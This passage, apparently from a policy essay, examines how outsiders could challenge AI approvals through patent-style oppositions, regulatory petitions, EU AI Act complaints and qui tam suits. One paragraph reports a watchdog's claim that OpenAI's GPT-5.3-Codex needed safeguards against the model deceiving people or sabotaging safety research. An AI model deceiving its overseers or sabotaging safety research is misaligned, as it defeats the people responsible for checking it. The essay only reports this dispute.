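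Some challengers have turned to ex parte reexamination, in which a person sends the USPTO evidence and then usually takes no further part. Requests reached a record 331 in the second quarter of 2026. But Unified Patents found that filings under all three procedures fell by 27 per cent in the first nine months of the year from the same period in 2025.

Courts have offered challengers little help. According to Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report* (2026), a November 2025 appeals court decision, *In re Motorola Solutions*, suggests that courts may be unable to review the director's discretion over these trials. An AI opposition law with the same gap would let an agency's head block challenges to the agency's own approvals.

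### Lemley's case for a quick first review

Lemley (2001), in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, argued that the USPTO should not try to catch every bad patent. Examiners spent an average of only 18 hours per application and missed a lot. But at most about 2 per cent of patents led to lawsuits, and Lemley guessed that about 5 per cent were either litigated or licensed for royalties. He argued that examining those few carefully when a dispute arose would be cheaper than examining every application more thoroughly.

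Lemley estimated that doubling examination time would cost $1.52 billion a year and save $262 million in litigation and licensing. Spread over 275,000 applications, that means spending about $5,500 on each to save about $950. More generally, extra review saves money if

*c < s · r · h*,

where *c* is the extra cost of reviewing one product, *s* is the share of products that ever matter, *r* is the chance that extra review stops one of those, and *h* is the cost avoided by stopping it. Lemley's argument depends mainly on *s* being small.

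Wasserman and Frakes (2019) disputed these numbers in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, using data on individual applications, and reached the opposite conclusion. They estimated that doubling examination time would cost $660 million and save over $900 million, according to a review on Jotwell. Only about $600 million of the savings would come from fewer lawsuits and board challenges. The result therefore depends on a further $300 million, which they expect applicants to save because examiners with more time would make fewer poor rejections.

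A patent can also do harm when no court has ruled on its validity. Schankerman and Schuett (2018), in *Patent Reform, Innovation, and the Scope of Competition Policy*, give the example of Amazon's patent on buying with one click. Amazon sued Barnes & Noble over it but settled before a court decided whether it was valid. Until it expired in 2017, other shops had to buy a licence or make their customers click more. Schankerman and Schuett estimate that only the most valuable 10 per cent of patents are potentially worth the cost of a challenge.

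Lemley's argument is weak for the most capable AI models. There are few of them and nearly all matter, so *s* is close to one, and *h* could be enormous. Suppose a thorough review costs $10 million and has a one in 1,000 chance of preventing a $100 billion accident. On average, the review prevents $100 million of harm, ten times its cost. The argument is more convincing for the thousands of small chatbots that hardly anyone will use, although a government would need to look again at any that became popular.

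Lemley could also rely on patent owners to reveal which patents mattered. A bad patent often costs a competitor little until its owner demands payment, and the competitor then knows which patent to challenge. Money can usually make up for the loss. A dangerous AI system may hurt someone before anyone knows to challenge it.

### Why worthwhile challenges may never happen

Lemley's approach also needs somebody to challenge the bad patents that matter. Robert Merges and the economist Joseph Farrell doubted that this would happen reliably. *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO* (2004) quotes their conclusion that patent owners and challengers often have very unequal incentives, which makes litigation a poor substitute for careful examination.

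Suppose a bad patent costs ten firms $1 million each, and a successful challenge would cost $3 million. A firm that challenged it alone would spend $3 million to save $1 million, so none would, even though the ten together would save $10 million. Four firms could share the cost and each come out $250,000 ahead. But each would rather save the full $1 million by letting others pay, which economists call free-riding.

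Uncertainty makes cooperation harder. If the challenge has only a 50 per cent chance of success, each firm's expected gain falls to $500,000, and at least seven firms must share the cost for joining to be worthwhile. In general, if a challenge costs *C* and succeeds with probability *p*, and success is worth *v* to each of *n* firms, one firm will file alone only if *pv* > *C*, but the challenge benefits the firms as a group whenever *npv* > *C*.

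Under American law, a firm that defeats a patent can't easily keep the benefit to itself. *Patent Law as Public Law* notes that the Supreme Court's *Blonder-Tongue* decision (1971) stops an owner from asserting a patent against anyone after one challenger has defeated it. The owner could lose income from all ten firms, so it might spend far more on defending the patent than any one firm would spend on attacking it, which could affect who wins.

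Competing firms may not much mind paying for a weak patent. Farrell and Shapiro found that rivals will accept fairly high royalties on each sale. If they all pay the same royalty, they can pass much of it on to customers, who have no part in the negotiation.

Companies can reduce the problem by funding challenges jointly. Unified Patents, for example, collects fees from member companies and files challenges in its own name. But the USPTO has restored strict rules on disclosing who is behind a challenge, according to Fish & Richardson's *Post-Grant Report*. Members that want to stay anonymous may therefore be less willing to take part. A government could instead pay successful challengers, as it does in qui tam suits.

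The problem would probably be worse for AI safety. As with lawsuits over small losses, no single user of the medicines assistant would spend $3 million to remove a danger spread across a million people, and many users wouldn't know the danger existed.

### Why competitors may file too many challenges

A rival AI company has the expertise and money to oppose an approval, and would benefit if the opposition succeeded. This solves part of the free-rider problem but can lead to challenges that do society more harm than good.

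Schankerman and Schuett explain how challenging a patent can cost society more than the harm it prevents. Suppose a patent gives its owner a $5 million advantage over its only rival but does $1 million of harm to the economy as a whole, and each side would spend $2 million fighting over it. The rival has good reason to file a challenge, but most of its gain would be the owner's loss. Society would spend $4 million to avoid $1 million of harm.

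Challengers can also use the process to demand money. In 2021, a new company called OpenSky challenged a patent owned by VLSI, which had just won a very large verdict against Intel. OpenSky then offered to undermine its own challenge if VLSI paid. The USPTO's director found this was an abuse of process, but the board still held the challenged claims invalid. A tribunal should therefore be able to penalise a challenger's conduct without discarding good evidence.

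Another danger is that the owner pays an opponent to withdraw. The EPO can continue an opposition after a withdrawal, and an AI tribunal would need the same power.

Rivals have the most reason to use challenges as a delaying tactic when a challenge keeps the product off the market. Until 1996, Japan let outsiders oppose patents before it granted them, and critics complained that competitors used this to delay patents on important inventions. Japan then switched to opposition after the grant. In AI, delaying a competitor's best model by a month could be worth far more than the cost of filing, even if the challenge would almost certainly fail.

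### What an AI version would need

To oppose an approval, outsiders need a published decision that gives the reviewer's reasons and specifies the exact version and uses it covers. The US government's clearance of GPT-5.6 would have been hard to oppose because there was no public standard to test it against.

The opponent also needs evidence. Patent opponents can read the whole application and much of the correspondence with the examiner, and they can search public documents for earlier inventions. An AI company's safety file, however, may contain trade secrets or explain how to make a model dangerous. One solution would be to publish a summary and show the full file only to approved experts under a duty of confidence. These experts would also need access to the model to run their own tests. Ordinary access is enough for some questions. For example, a pharmacist could enter realistic lists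 of six drugs into the medicines assistant and record any dangerous answers.

A nine-month window suits AI poorly because a company may have replaced the model by then, while some harms take longer to appear. A patent's validity depends mostly on what people knew at a fixed date, but an AI system can become more dangerous when users find new uses for it. It might be better to have a short window for objections to the original evidence and let opponents return if important new evidence emerged or the system changed substantially. The bar on repeating arguments would then apply only to evidence that was already available.

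The tribunal should include technical experts who did not work on the original approval. It could require an opponent to show a reasonable likelihood of success before ordering a full hearing, as inter partes review does. But a court should be able to review refusals to hold a hearing, so that the approving agency cannot quietly shut the procedure down. Low fees and a rule that anyone may file would help non-profits, while orders to pay the other side's costs could discourage abuse.

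Finally, the law must decide whether the system stays in use during the case. A European patent stays in force while it is being opposed, and the same default for AI would stop a rival from blocking a product just by filing. The tribunal would still need power to suspend a system if the early evidence was serious enough, and suspension can be the better choice even when the opponent will probably lose. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the medicines assistant is dangerous. If it is, it does $300 million of harm a month, and if it is safe, it provides $20 million of benefit a month. Keeping it in use then causes $30 million of expected harm each month, while suspending it loses $18 million of expected benefit.

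This power would come too late for an open-weight model, so any opposition would have to happen after approval but before the developer publishes the weights. Everyone would then have to wait, which would bring back the incentive to file purely for delay.

No AI law in force in the European Union, the United States or China appears to contain a full opposition procedure. The nearest provision is Article 44 of the EU's AI Act, which requires an appeal procedure against the decisions of notified bodies, including the certificates they issue. But most providers of high-risk systems assess their own systems and never receive a certificate. The article also does not specify who may appeal, how long they have or whether they can see the safety file.

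US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers to take part in a government testing programme before deploying their most advanced systems, but it would not give outsiders a way to oppose the result.

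## Citizen petitions and complaints to regulators

Outsiders who have no right to oppose an approval can still ask a regulator to act. They can do so at any time after release, even about products that never needed approval, including most AI systems in the United States. Petitions are fairly easy to file, but regulators can take years to answer them, and courts often refuse to review the answers.

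### From filing to answer at the FDA

Anyone may petition the FDA, including people who are not US citizens. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Initiation of administrative proceedings*, they can ask the agency to issue, change or revoke a regulation or order, or to take or avoid any other administrative action. If the FDA regulated the medicines assistant as a medical device, the pharmacist who spotted its flaw could petition for a warning or withdrawal even if the flaw had not harmed them.

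The petitioner has to state exactly what the FDA should do and give the supporting facts and law. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Citizen petition* also requires petitioners to include any unfavorable information they know of and to certify that they have done so. The FDA then opens a public file, where anyone can comment for or against the request.

The FDA must respond to the petitioner within 180 days. It can grant the petition in whole or in part, deny it, or dismiss it if later events have made it moot. It can also send a "tentative response" explaining why it hasn't decided yet, for example because it has other priorities. This response meets the deadline, and the rule sets no date for a final answer.

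After the FDA makes a final decision, the petitioner can ask it to reconsider or suspend that decision, but anyone with new evidence must file a new petition. The petitioner can also sue. A court will ask whether the petitioner has standing and whether the law allows judges to review that kind of decision.

### Who petitions and who succeeds

Ordinary citizens file only a small share of citizen petitions. *Petitioning the FDA to Improve Pharmaceutical, Device and Public Health Safety* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2016) examined 1,915 petitions filed between 2001 and 2013. Most came from manufacturers acting against other manufacturers, and only 346 (18 per cent) came from individuals, non-profits and others outside the industry.

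By March 2016, the FDA had granted or denied 204 of those 346 petitions, and another 127 were still pending. It granted at least one substantive request in 23 of the 204, about 11 per cent, and granted only five petitions in full. Final decisions took 2.85 years on average. The average wait was probably longer, because this figure leaves out the pending petitions, some of which were more than ten years old.

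Most successful petitions led to new warnings or label changes. Of the petitions the FDA granted in full, only one persuaded it to take major safety action on a prescription drug. In that petition, filed in December 2009, the consumer group Public Citizen asked for a ban on the weight-loss drug sibutramine. The FDA agreed in January 2011, but the manufacturer had already withdrawn the drug at the FDA's request, so the formal decision changed little.

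The FDA rejected most of the others on scientific grounds, either because it read the evidence differently or because the petitioner had not supplied enough. The petitioner has the burden of proof, which is hard to meet without access to the manufacturer's data. Good evidence seems to help. The attorneys general of Connecticut and Illinois each won a partial grant with a petition that included data from outside experts, while four of their earlier petitions without such data failed. Some requests were hopeless, such as one to ban fluoride compounds in public drinking water, which a different agency regulates, so the low success rate doesn't show that the FDA ignores good petitions.

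### Petitions as a delaying tactic

A company that sells a brand-name drug can petition the FDA not to approve a cheaper generic copy. If the FDA holds back the generic while it considers the petition, the company gains from the delay even if the petition eventually fails. Feldman, Frondorf and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games*, give the example of Sovaldi, a hepatitis C drug with US sales of $7.9 billion in 2014. If competition cut those sales by only 10 per cent, each day of delay would be worth about $2.2 million. A petition that cost $1 million to prepare would pay for itself if it delayed the generic by half a day.

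Feldman and colleagues found that nearly 15 per cent of all petitions to the FDA between 2000 and 2012 could have delayed a generic. Companies most often filed these in the last six months before the FDA approved the generic. The results make it hard to believe that most of the late petitions came from companies that had just discovered a real problem, though late filing does not prove a bad motive. In *Citizen Petitions*, Carrier and Minniti (2016) studied the petitions against pending generics from 2011 to 2015. Brand-name companies filed 92 per cent of them, and the FDA rejected 92 per cent. Teva filed eight petitions to protect its multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone, and Bayer filed one a day before its patent on the Mirena contraceptive device expired.

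The FDA's own figures show a lower denial rate. Its *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* covers 265 such petitions resolved between 2008 and 2023, and counts 71 per cent as denied, 4 per cent as granted and 22 per cent as partly granted. Much of the difference probably comes from how each source classifies mixed decisions.

Congress tried to stop the abuse in 2007. The FDA may no longer delay a generic because of a petition unless it finds that public health requires the delay, and it must decide the petition within 150 days. Feldman and colleagues concluded that this had not worked, but the number of these petitions has since dropped. The FDA received only four in the 2023 fiscal year, and they delayed none of that year's 841 approvals. The agency thinks its 2019 guidance may have helped. In it, the FDA said it would report petitions filed mainly for delay to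 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law.

Punishing abuse of citizen petitions has proved difficult. GaBI Online's *Delaying generics using citizen petitions* describes how the FTC accused the drug company ViroPharma of filing repeated, unsupported petitions to keep generic versions of the antibiotic vancomycin off the market. In 2019, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case because the FTC had sued nearly five years after the conduct ended. The court did not decide whether the petitions were unlawful.

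The FDA admits that it met the 150-day deadline partly by taking staff away from other work, including other citizen petitions. A company protecting its sales could therefore get an answer in five months while a patient group with a safety concern waited for years. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it set strict deadlines only for disputes between developers.

### Cars and nuclear plants

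Car owners can report a single incident to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) or file a defect petition with evidence about many vehicles. Anyone may file a petition, and NHTSA has 120 days to grant or deny it. Granting it only opens an investigation, which may not lead to a recall. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of agency action on the petition* lets NHTSA consider its resources, its priorities and its chances of winning in court, so it can deny a petition with good evidence.

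NHTSA often misses its deadline. *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), a report by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that defect petitions in a sample of investigations from 2018 and 2019 had been open for 339 days on average. One petitioner waited 695 days for a denial. Staff blamed limited resources, among other things, and said that managers needed extra time to word denials tactfully. An earlier Associated Press review of all 15 petitions that drivers had filed since 2010 found that NHTSA had missed the deadline on 12, according to Claims Journal (2014).

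NHTSA has also been late in deciding more recent petitions. A petitioner claimed in March 2023 that the design of Tesla's controls could lead drivers to press the wrong pedal. NHTSA closed the matter three years later after finding no evidence of a defect, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Closes Defect Petition Covering 2 Million Tesla Vehicles* (2026). Another petitioner complained in November 2025 that the emergency door releases in a Tesla Model 3 were hard to find. NHTSA published its *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2026) the following July. It thought a new rule would address the issue better than an investigation.

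Slow action on a petition can leave people at risk. In November 2009, the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, petitioned NHTSA about fires in Jeeps. NHTSA took more than nine months to open an investigation, and Chrysler agreed to a recall only in June 2013. The group's director told the Associated Press that at least 31 people had died in fiery rear-end crashes since the petition. Chrysler maintained that the vehicles were no worse than comparable ones, so a faster recall might not have saved all of those people. A stricter deadline for answering petitions would not have shortened most of the delay, which came after NHTSA had granted the petition.

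The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a similar procedure. Anyone can ask it to modify, suspend or revoke a nuclear plant's licence by naming the action they want and the facts that support it. NRC staff must either start a proceeding or explain in writing why they won't. They must do this "within a reasonable time", but have no fixed deadline. The commissioners can choose to review a refusal, but the petitioner cannot appeal to them. President Trump ordered a complete revision of the NRC's regulations in May 2025, which may change these details.

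The NRC has one advantage over NHTSA. It licensed the plant, so it already holds the safety records and can check a petitioner's claims against them. A regulator that had approved an AI model could do the same, but one that first heard of the model from a petition would have to start by asking the developer for information.

### Why a right to petition is not a right to a remedy

The Administrative Procedure Act, a general statute on how US agencies work, lets interested people petition an agency to issue, change or repeal a rule. The agency must consider the petition and respond within a reasonable time, but it does not have to grant it (Congressional Research Service, *Petitions for Rulemaking*). If the agency never answers, a court can order it to decide, but usually cannot tell it what to decide.

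Courts will review an agency's refusal to make a rule, but they defer heavily to the agency. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court found that the Environmental Protection Agency had given inadequate reasons for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars.

Courts are much less willing to review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) began when prisoners facing execution asked the FDA to act against the use of certain drugs for lethal injection, a purpose the agency had never approved. The FDA refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review such a decision. Three years later, an appeals court applied this rule to NHTSA's denial of a defect petition. According to *Motor Vehicle Safety* (1990), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the judges found no standard in the statute or regulations for judging the denial.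 There are a few exceptions, such as when an agency's policy is so extreme that it has abandoned its legal duties.

Congress could let courts review these refusals. In 1989 a Senate committee approved a bill that would have allowed review of NHTSA's, but the full Senate removed the provision. Transportation officials had argued that a flood of lawsuits would pull engineers and lawyers away from the defects they had chosen to pursue. The director of the Center for Auto Safety replied that the group had sued over a denial only once, and that the threat of review would make NHTSA take its critics more seriously. One lawsuit since the petition procedure began in 1974 is some evidence against a flood, although people might sue more often if they knew courts could review denials.

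An AI safety group that petitions for a rule covering all AI medical assistants has a better chance of getting a court to review a regulator's refusal than one that petitions for action against a single company. But a rule takes longer to write, and the assistants stay in use in the meantime.

### Standing after *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*

Even where courts can review a refusal, the petitioner needs standing. The US Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court takes this to mean that a person who sues must have, or soon face, a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy.

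*FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) shows the difficulty facing groups that object to a product they do not use. Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion challenged the FDA's decisions in 2016 and 2021 to relax its conditions on mifepristone, an abortion drug. Two of the associations had petitioned against the drug in 2002, and the FDA did not deny that petition until 2016.

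The Supreme Court unanimously held that neither the doctors nor the associations had standing. The doctors did not prescribe the drug, but they said they might have to treat patients with complications against their conscience. The Court found that federal law already allowed them to refuse, and that their predictions of financial harm were too speculative. It also held that the associations could not gain standing by spending money on studies and petitions.

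Suppose a federal agency approves the medicines assistant and then denies an AI safety group's petition to withdraw it. Even if the group had spent $500,000 on tests showing that the assistant gives dangerous answers, that spending would not give it standing under the 2024 decision. The group would have a better case for standing if it found a member who takes six drugs and whose clinic relies on the assistant, because a group can sue on behalf of a member who could sue alone. A member who could easily stop using the assistant would have a weaker claim.

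Catastrophic risks are harder to bring to court. In 2006, a federal appeals court let an environmental group challenge an exemption for an ozone-depleting chemical. An opposing party estimated each person's lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer from it at about 1 in 200,000, and the court inferred that two to four of the group's nearly 500,000 members would develop cancer. But in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to accept a statistical likelihood of harm to some unnamed member. An AI safety group that put the chance of a model causing a pandemic at 1 in 1,000 could name its members, but could not show that any of them faced more danger than anyone else. A court might well call the injury speculative, even if it would be very large.

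Lawmakers can partly work around the constitutional limit on who may sue. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court allowed voters to sue for information that they said the law required a political group to disclose. If Congress required AI developers to publish safety reports, an outside group might have standing to demand a missing report, even if it could not sue over the danger itself. The constitutional limit applies only to federal courts, so a state can let more people sue in its own courts.

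### What happened to complaints about AI

On 30 March 2023, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and stop further commercial releases of GPT-4. The center called the model biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but it does not have to rule on complaints from the public. In July, news organisations reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, partly over false statements ChatGPT made about people. FTC investigations are normally confidential, so it is unclear how much the complaint contributed to this one. GPT-4 remained in ChatGPT until April 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with a newer model.

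Public Citizen petitioned the Federal Election Commission in May 2023 for a rule on deceptive AI-generated campaign material. The commissioners split evenly in June, so the petition failed, and Public Citizen filed a new version in July. In September 2024, the commission declined to write a rule and instead issued an interpretation saying that an existing ban on fraudulently speaking for a rival campaign applies regardless of the technology used. This clarified the law a little, but it came 14 months after the second petition and less than seven weeks before the presidential election.

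Public Citizen then wrote directly to a developer. Its *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025), a letter to Altman dated 10 November, called on OpenAI to remove its video generator from its apps, website and API. The group's press release cited concerns including political disinformation, harassment and the use of people's likenesses. The letter did not start any legal process, and OpenAI had no duty to answer it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had already restricted videos of public figures after protests from their families' estates and an actors' union. Those objectors may have had more influence because they could threaten to sue over the likenesses.

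The most specific complaint came from the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, in February 2026. A California law known as SB 53, in force since January, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company rated as a high cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project thought this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and that its tests suggested the model could not.

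The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's safety report with its published framework without seeing any secret documents, whereas anyone opposing the government's clearance of GPT-5.6 had no published standard to work from. But OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so part of the dispute depended on internal evidence that outsiders could not check.

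The Midas Project also had no way to get a ruling, because only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. SB 53 lets developers revise their frameworks, so OpenAI could reword the disputed passage before its next release.

### Complaints under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act provides three ways to bring a problem to the authorities. Two of them concern general-purpose models, which the European Commission supervises through its AI Office.

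| Route | Who may use it | What they may report | What the authority must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 85 | Any person or organisation | A suspected breach of the Act | Take the complaint into account in its market surveillance and handle it under its own procedures |
| Article 89 | A downstream provider, meaning a company that builds an AI model into its own system | A suspected breach by the developer of a general-purpose model | The article sets no deadline and does not require a decision |
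| Article 90 | The scientific panel, a group of independent experts chosen by the Commission | A concrete risk at EU level, or a model that meets the Act's test for systemic risk | The Commission may investigate, after informing a board of national representatives, but does not have to |

Article 85 is the most open of these, because complainants need only grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act and don't have to show any injury. Complaints go to national market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale. But a system can be dangerous without breaching a rule that is already in force. If the medicines assistant counted as a high-risk medical device, a complaint could not rely on the high-risk duties until August 2028, when they would begin to apply to it.

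Article 85 is also weaker than the EU's data protection law. A person who complains to a data protection authority can go to court if the authority does not deal with the complaint or report on its progress within three months. The AI Act has no such provision, though complainants can still use any remedies that national law offers.

Downstream providers may be better informed than the public. The company selling the medicines assistant would probably notice if the underlying model started giving worse answers, and it could use Article 89 to report a developer that had not supplied the technical documents the Act requires. Its complaint would have to identify the facts and the rules at issue. But the company depends on that developer for its product, so it might not want to complain.

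The scientific panel does not have this conflict. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, which the Midas Project could not do in California. An alert under Article 90 can lead the Commission to evaluate the model and, if necessary, require its withdrawal. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but the Act does not require it to act on an alert, even one about a serious risk.

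## Qui tam suits by private enforcers

A relator can take a qui tam suit straight to court, while a person who petitions a regulator has to wait for the regulator to act. The relator's share of the money recovered can make it worthwhile for one person to bring a case that benefits everyone, which eases the free-rider problem that discourages patent challenges. The main American law that allows these suits is the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 to punish suppliers who cheated the Union army. It covers fraud against the government, so it applies to an AI company only where public money is at stake.

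### From a sealed complaint to an award

Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs pays $20 million for the medicines assistant. The contract requires the company to disclose every serious failure in its tests, and the company certifies that it has done so. One of its engineers knows that the company left out a set of dangerous answers to patients on six drugs.

The engineer can become a relator without having suffered any loss. Under the U.S. Code, the engineer files a complaint in a federal court and gives the government a written account of substantially all the important evidence. The complaint stays secret, or "under seal", for at least 60 days while the government investigates, and the company does not get a copy during this time. The government can ask the court for extensions, which may keep the case secret for years.

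The government then chooses whether to join. If it joins, it runs the case and the relator takes a secondary role. If it declines, the relator can carry on alone, though the government may join later if it has good cause. Nobody else can bring a related suit on the same facts, so an insider who hesitates may lose the award to a colleague.

In court, the relator or the government must show that the company more likely than not made a false claim and did so knowingly. Deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth both count as knowledge, and they need not prove that the company intended to defraud. The company then owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim, which after inflation adjustments was between about $14,300 and $28,600 as of 2025. If the assistant was worthless to the department, the loss is $20 million and the damages are $60 million. If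 it was worth $15 million despite the flaw, the loss is $5 million and the damages are $15 million.

The relator receives 15 to 25 per cent of the proceeds if the government joins, and 25 to 30 per cent if it does not. On $60 million, that is $9 million to $15 million with the government, or $15 million to $18 million without it. The company also pays the relator's reasonable legal costs. A court can reduce the award if the relator planned the fraud, and a relator who is criminally convicted for taking part in it gets nothing. A relator who proceeds without the government and loses may have to pay the company's legal fees if the suit was clearly frivolous.

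The Act favours people with their own information. Courts generally dismiss a suit that repeats allegations from the news media or a federal report, unless the relator was an original source or the government opposes dismissal. The pharmacist who found the assistant's flaw by testing it could sue, but would have trouble showing that the company knew about the flaw when it signed the certificate.

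### Filings, recoveries and delays

Relators filed 1,297 suits in the year to September 2025, about a third more than the previous record of 980, set the year before. According to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, more than $5.3 billion of that year's $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments came from qui tam suits, including some filed in earlier years. Health care accounted for over $5.7 billion of the $6.8 billion. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports more than $1.8 billion in settlements and judgments announced in the first half of 2026.

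The government has not yet collected all of this money. TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, from a group that supports whistleblowers, reports that suits the government had declined to join accounted for $2.29 billion. Most of that came from judgments of $1.6 billion against Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, and $290 million against CVS Caremark, which both companies have appealed. Relators received about $330 million during the year, or 6.2 per cent of the qui tam total, largely because they get no award from these judgments until the appeals finish.

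The Justice Department's annual figures do not show how long suits take, but a 2006 GAO review put the median at 38 months for suits the government had joined. Contested suits can take far longer. The suit against Janssen began in 2012 and was still on appeal in 2026, when the court sent the parties to mediation.

### Why relators have standing, and the case against them

A relator has usually suffered no injury, which would normally keep them out of federal court, as it often does outside groups that object to a regulator's decision. The Supreme Court explained why relators are different in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000). A former lawyer for the agency alleged that it had overstated its employees' hours to get more federal money. The Court held that the prospect of an award would not be enough for standing by itself. But the Act in effect transfers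 part of the government's claim for damages to the relator, who can therefore rely on the government's injury. The Court also noted the long history of such suits in England and early America. (The lawyer lost anyway, because the Act does not let a private person sue a state.)

That decision left open a second constitutional question. Article II gives the president executive power and the duty to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and it sets rules for appointing federal officers. Critics argue that a relator enforces federal law without an appointment and without answering to the president. Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) traces the recent wave of challenges to a 2023 dissent by Justice Clarence Thomas, who found substantial arguments that qui tam suits are unconstitutional. Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett expressed similar doubts in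 the same case.

In September 2024, a federal judge in Florida accepted this argument and dismissed a suit by Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor who had accused health-care companies of exaggerating patients' illnesses to get higher Medicare payments. The judge held that relators are officers of the United States and must be properly appointed. On 1 September 2026, the Eleventh Circuit appeals court reversed the decision. It reasoned that a relator does not hold a "continuing position", because the role ends with the case and belongs to one person. Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) notes that four other appeals courts had already rejected similar challenges.

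But the Eleventh Circuit sent *Zafirov* back to the trial judge to consider whether qui tam suits take executive power away from the president. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* identifies two more challenges, one in the Janssen appeal and one before the Fifth Circuit, where the Justice Department has intervened to defend the Act. The Supreme Court declined to hear another company's case in May 2026. Relators can therefore still sue throughout the country, but Congress would take a risk by basing AI enforcement on suits whose constitutionality at least three justices doubt.

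### What the Act can reach in AI

*Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (Fina and Suzor, 2025) reports that the potential value of federal AI contracts rose from about $356 million to $4.6 billion between the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years. A company could break the Act by exaggerating what its system can do, hiding a failed test, or falsely certifying that it had followed a safety standard. The Act also covers causing someone else to make a false claim. If a company lied to a hospital about the medicines assistant and the hospital then billed Medicare for using it, the company might be liable even though it never billed the government itself.

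The false statement must also be material, which the U.S. Code defines as having "a natural tendency to influence, or be capable of influencing" a payment. The Supreme Court applied this test strictly in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). The parents of a teenager who died after treatment at a Massachusetts clinic alleged that the clinic had billed Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, without disclosing that some of its staff lacked the required qualifications. The Court held that such an omission can make a bill fraudulent, but that calling a requirement a condition of payment does not by itself make it material. If the government pays despite knowing about a violation, its payment is strong evidence that the violation was not material.

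This could be a serious obstacle in AI cases. If the veterans' department learned about the missing test results but kept using the assistant because it had no good substitute, the company could argue that the results never mattered to the purchase. An agency could make the requirement easier to enforce by stating in the contract which results would stop it from buying, and by refusing to pay suppliers that conceal them.

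*Escobar* also shows why harm to the public is not enough for a qui tam suit. The parents could sue under the Act because Medicaid had paid the clinic. If the medicines assistant injured a thousand people who had bought it privately, they might have good claims for damages, but a relator would have no false claim to sue over. The same is true of a dangerous open-weight model that anyone can download for free. Lying to the officials who reviewed GPT-5.6 before its release could be a crime, but it would not break the False Claims Act unless the lie affected a payment.

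No public settlement under the Act appears to have been based on a false claim about the safety of an AI model. The closest examples involve cybersecurity, where contractors often assess themselves. In June 2026, the defence contractor LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144 over allegations that it had not met the security requirements in its Navy contracts (Sidley, *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor*, 2026). The National Law Review explained that no whistleblower received an award because the government started the case itself. *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M* (Smoak, 2026) describes a larger settlement, in a case started by a whistleblower, over security requirements in contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. If the government joined that suit, the whistleblower's share would be between $1.95 million and $3.25 million.

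An AI developer that falsely certified its own safety tests would be in much the same position as these contractors, except that a court can compare a contractor's security with a detailed federal standard. A court would find it much harder to call a claim like "safe for patients" false unless the contract limited how many dangerous answers the system could give.

Similar accusations have arisen over AI. In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which had advertised a very low rate of serious errors in software that summarised hospital patients' records. The case relied on a state law against deceptive trade practices. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (2026) concerns a company's alleged ability to predict world events. The headline describes the sort of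 conduct the Act could cover, but it doesn't show that anyone has sued, and a relator's suit might still be under seal.

### Protection without a reward

Most laws and bills written for AI whistleblowers protect them from retaliation but pay them nothing for reporting. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the most serious safety risks at frontier model developers. They can report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

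This protection is narrow. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. An engineer worried about bad advice on medicines would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so even a 30 per cent share would be at most $300,000 per violation.

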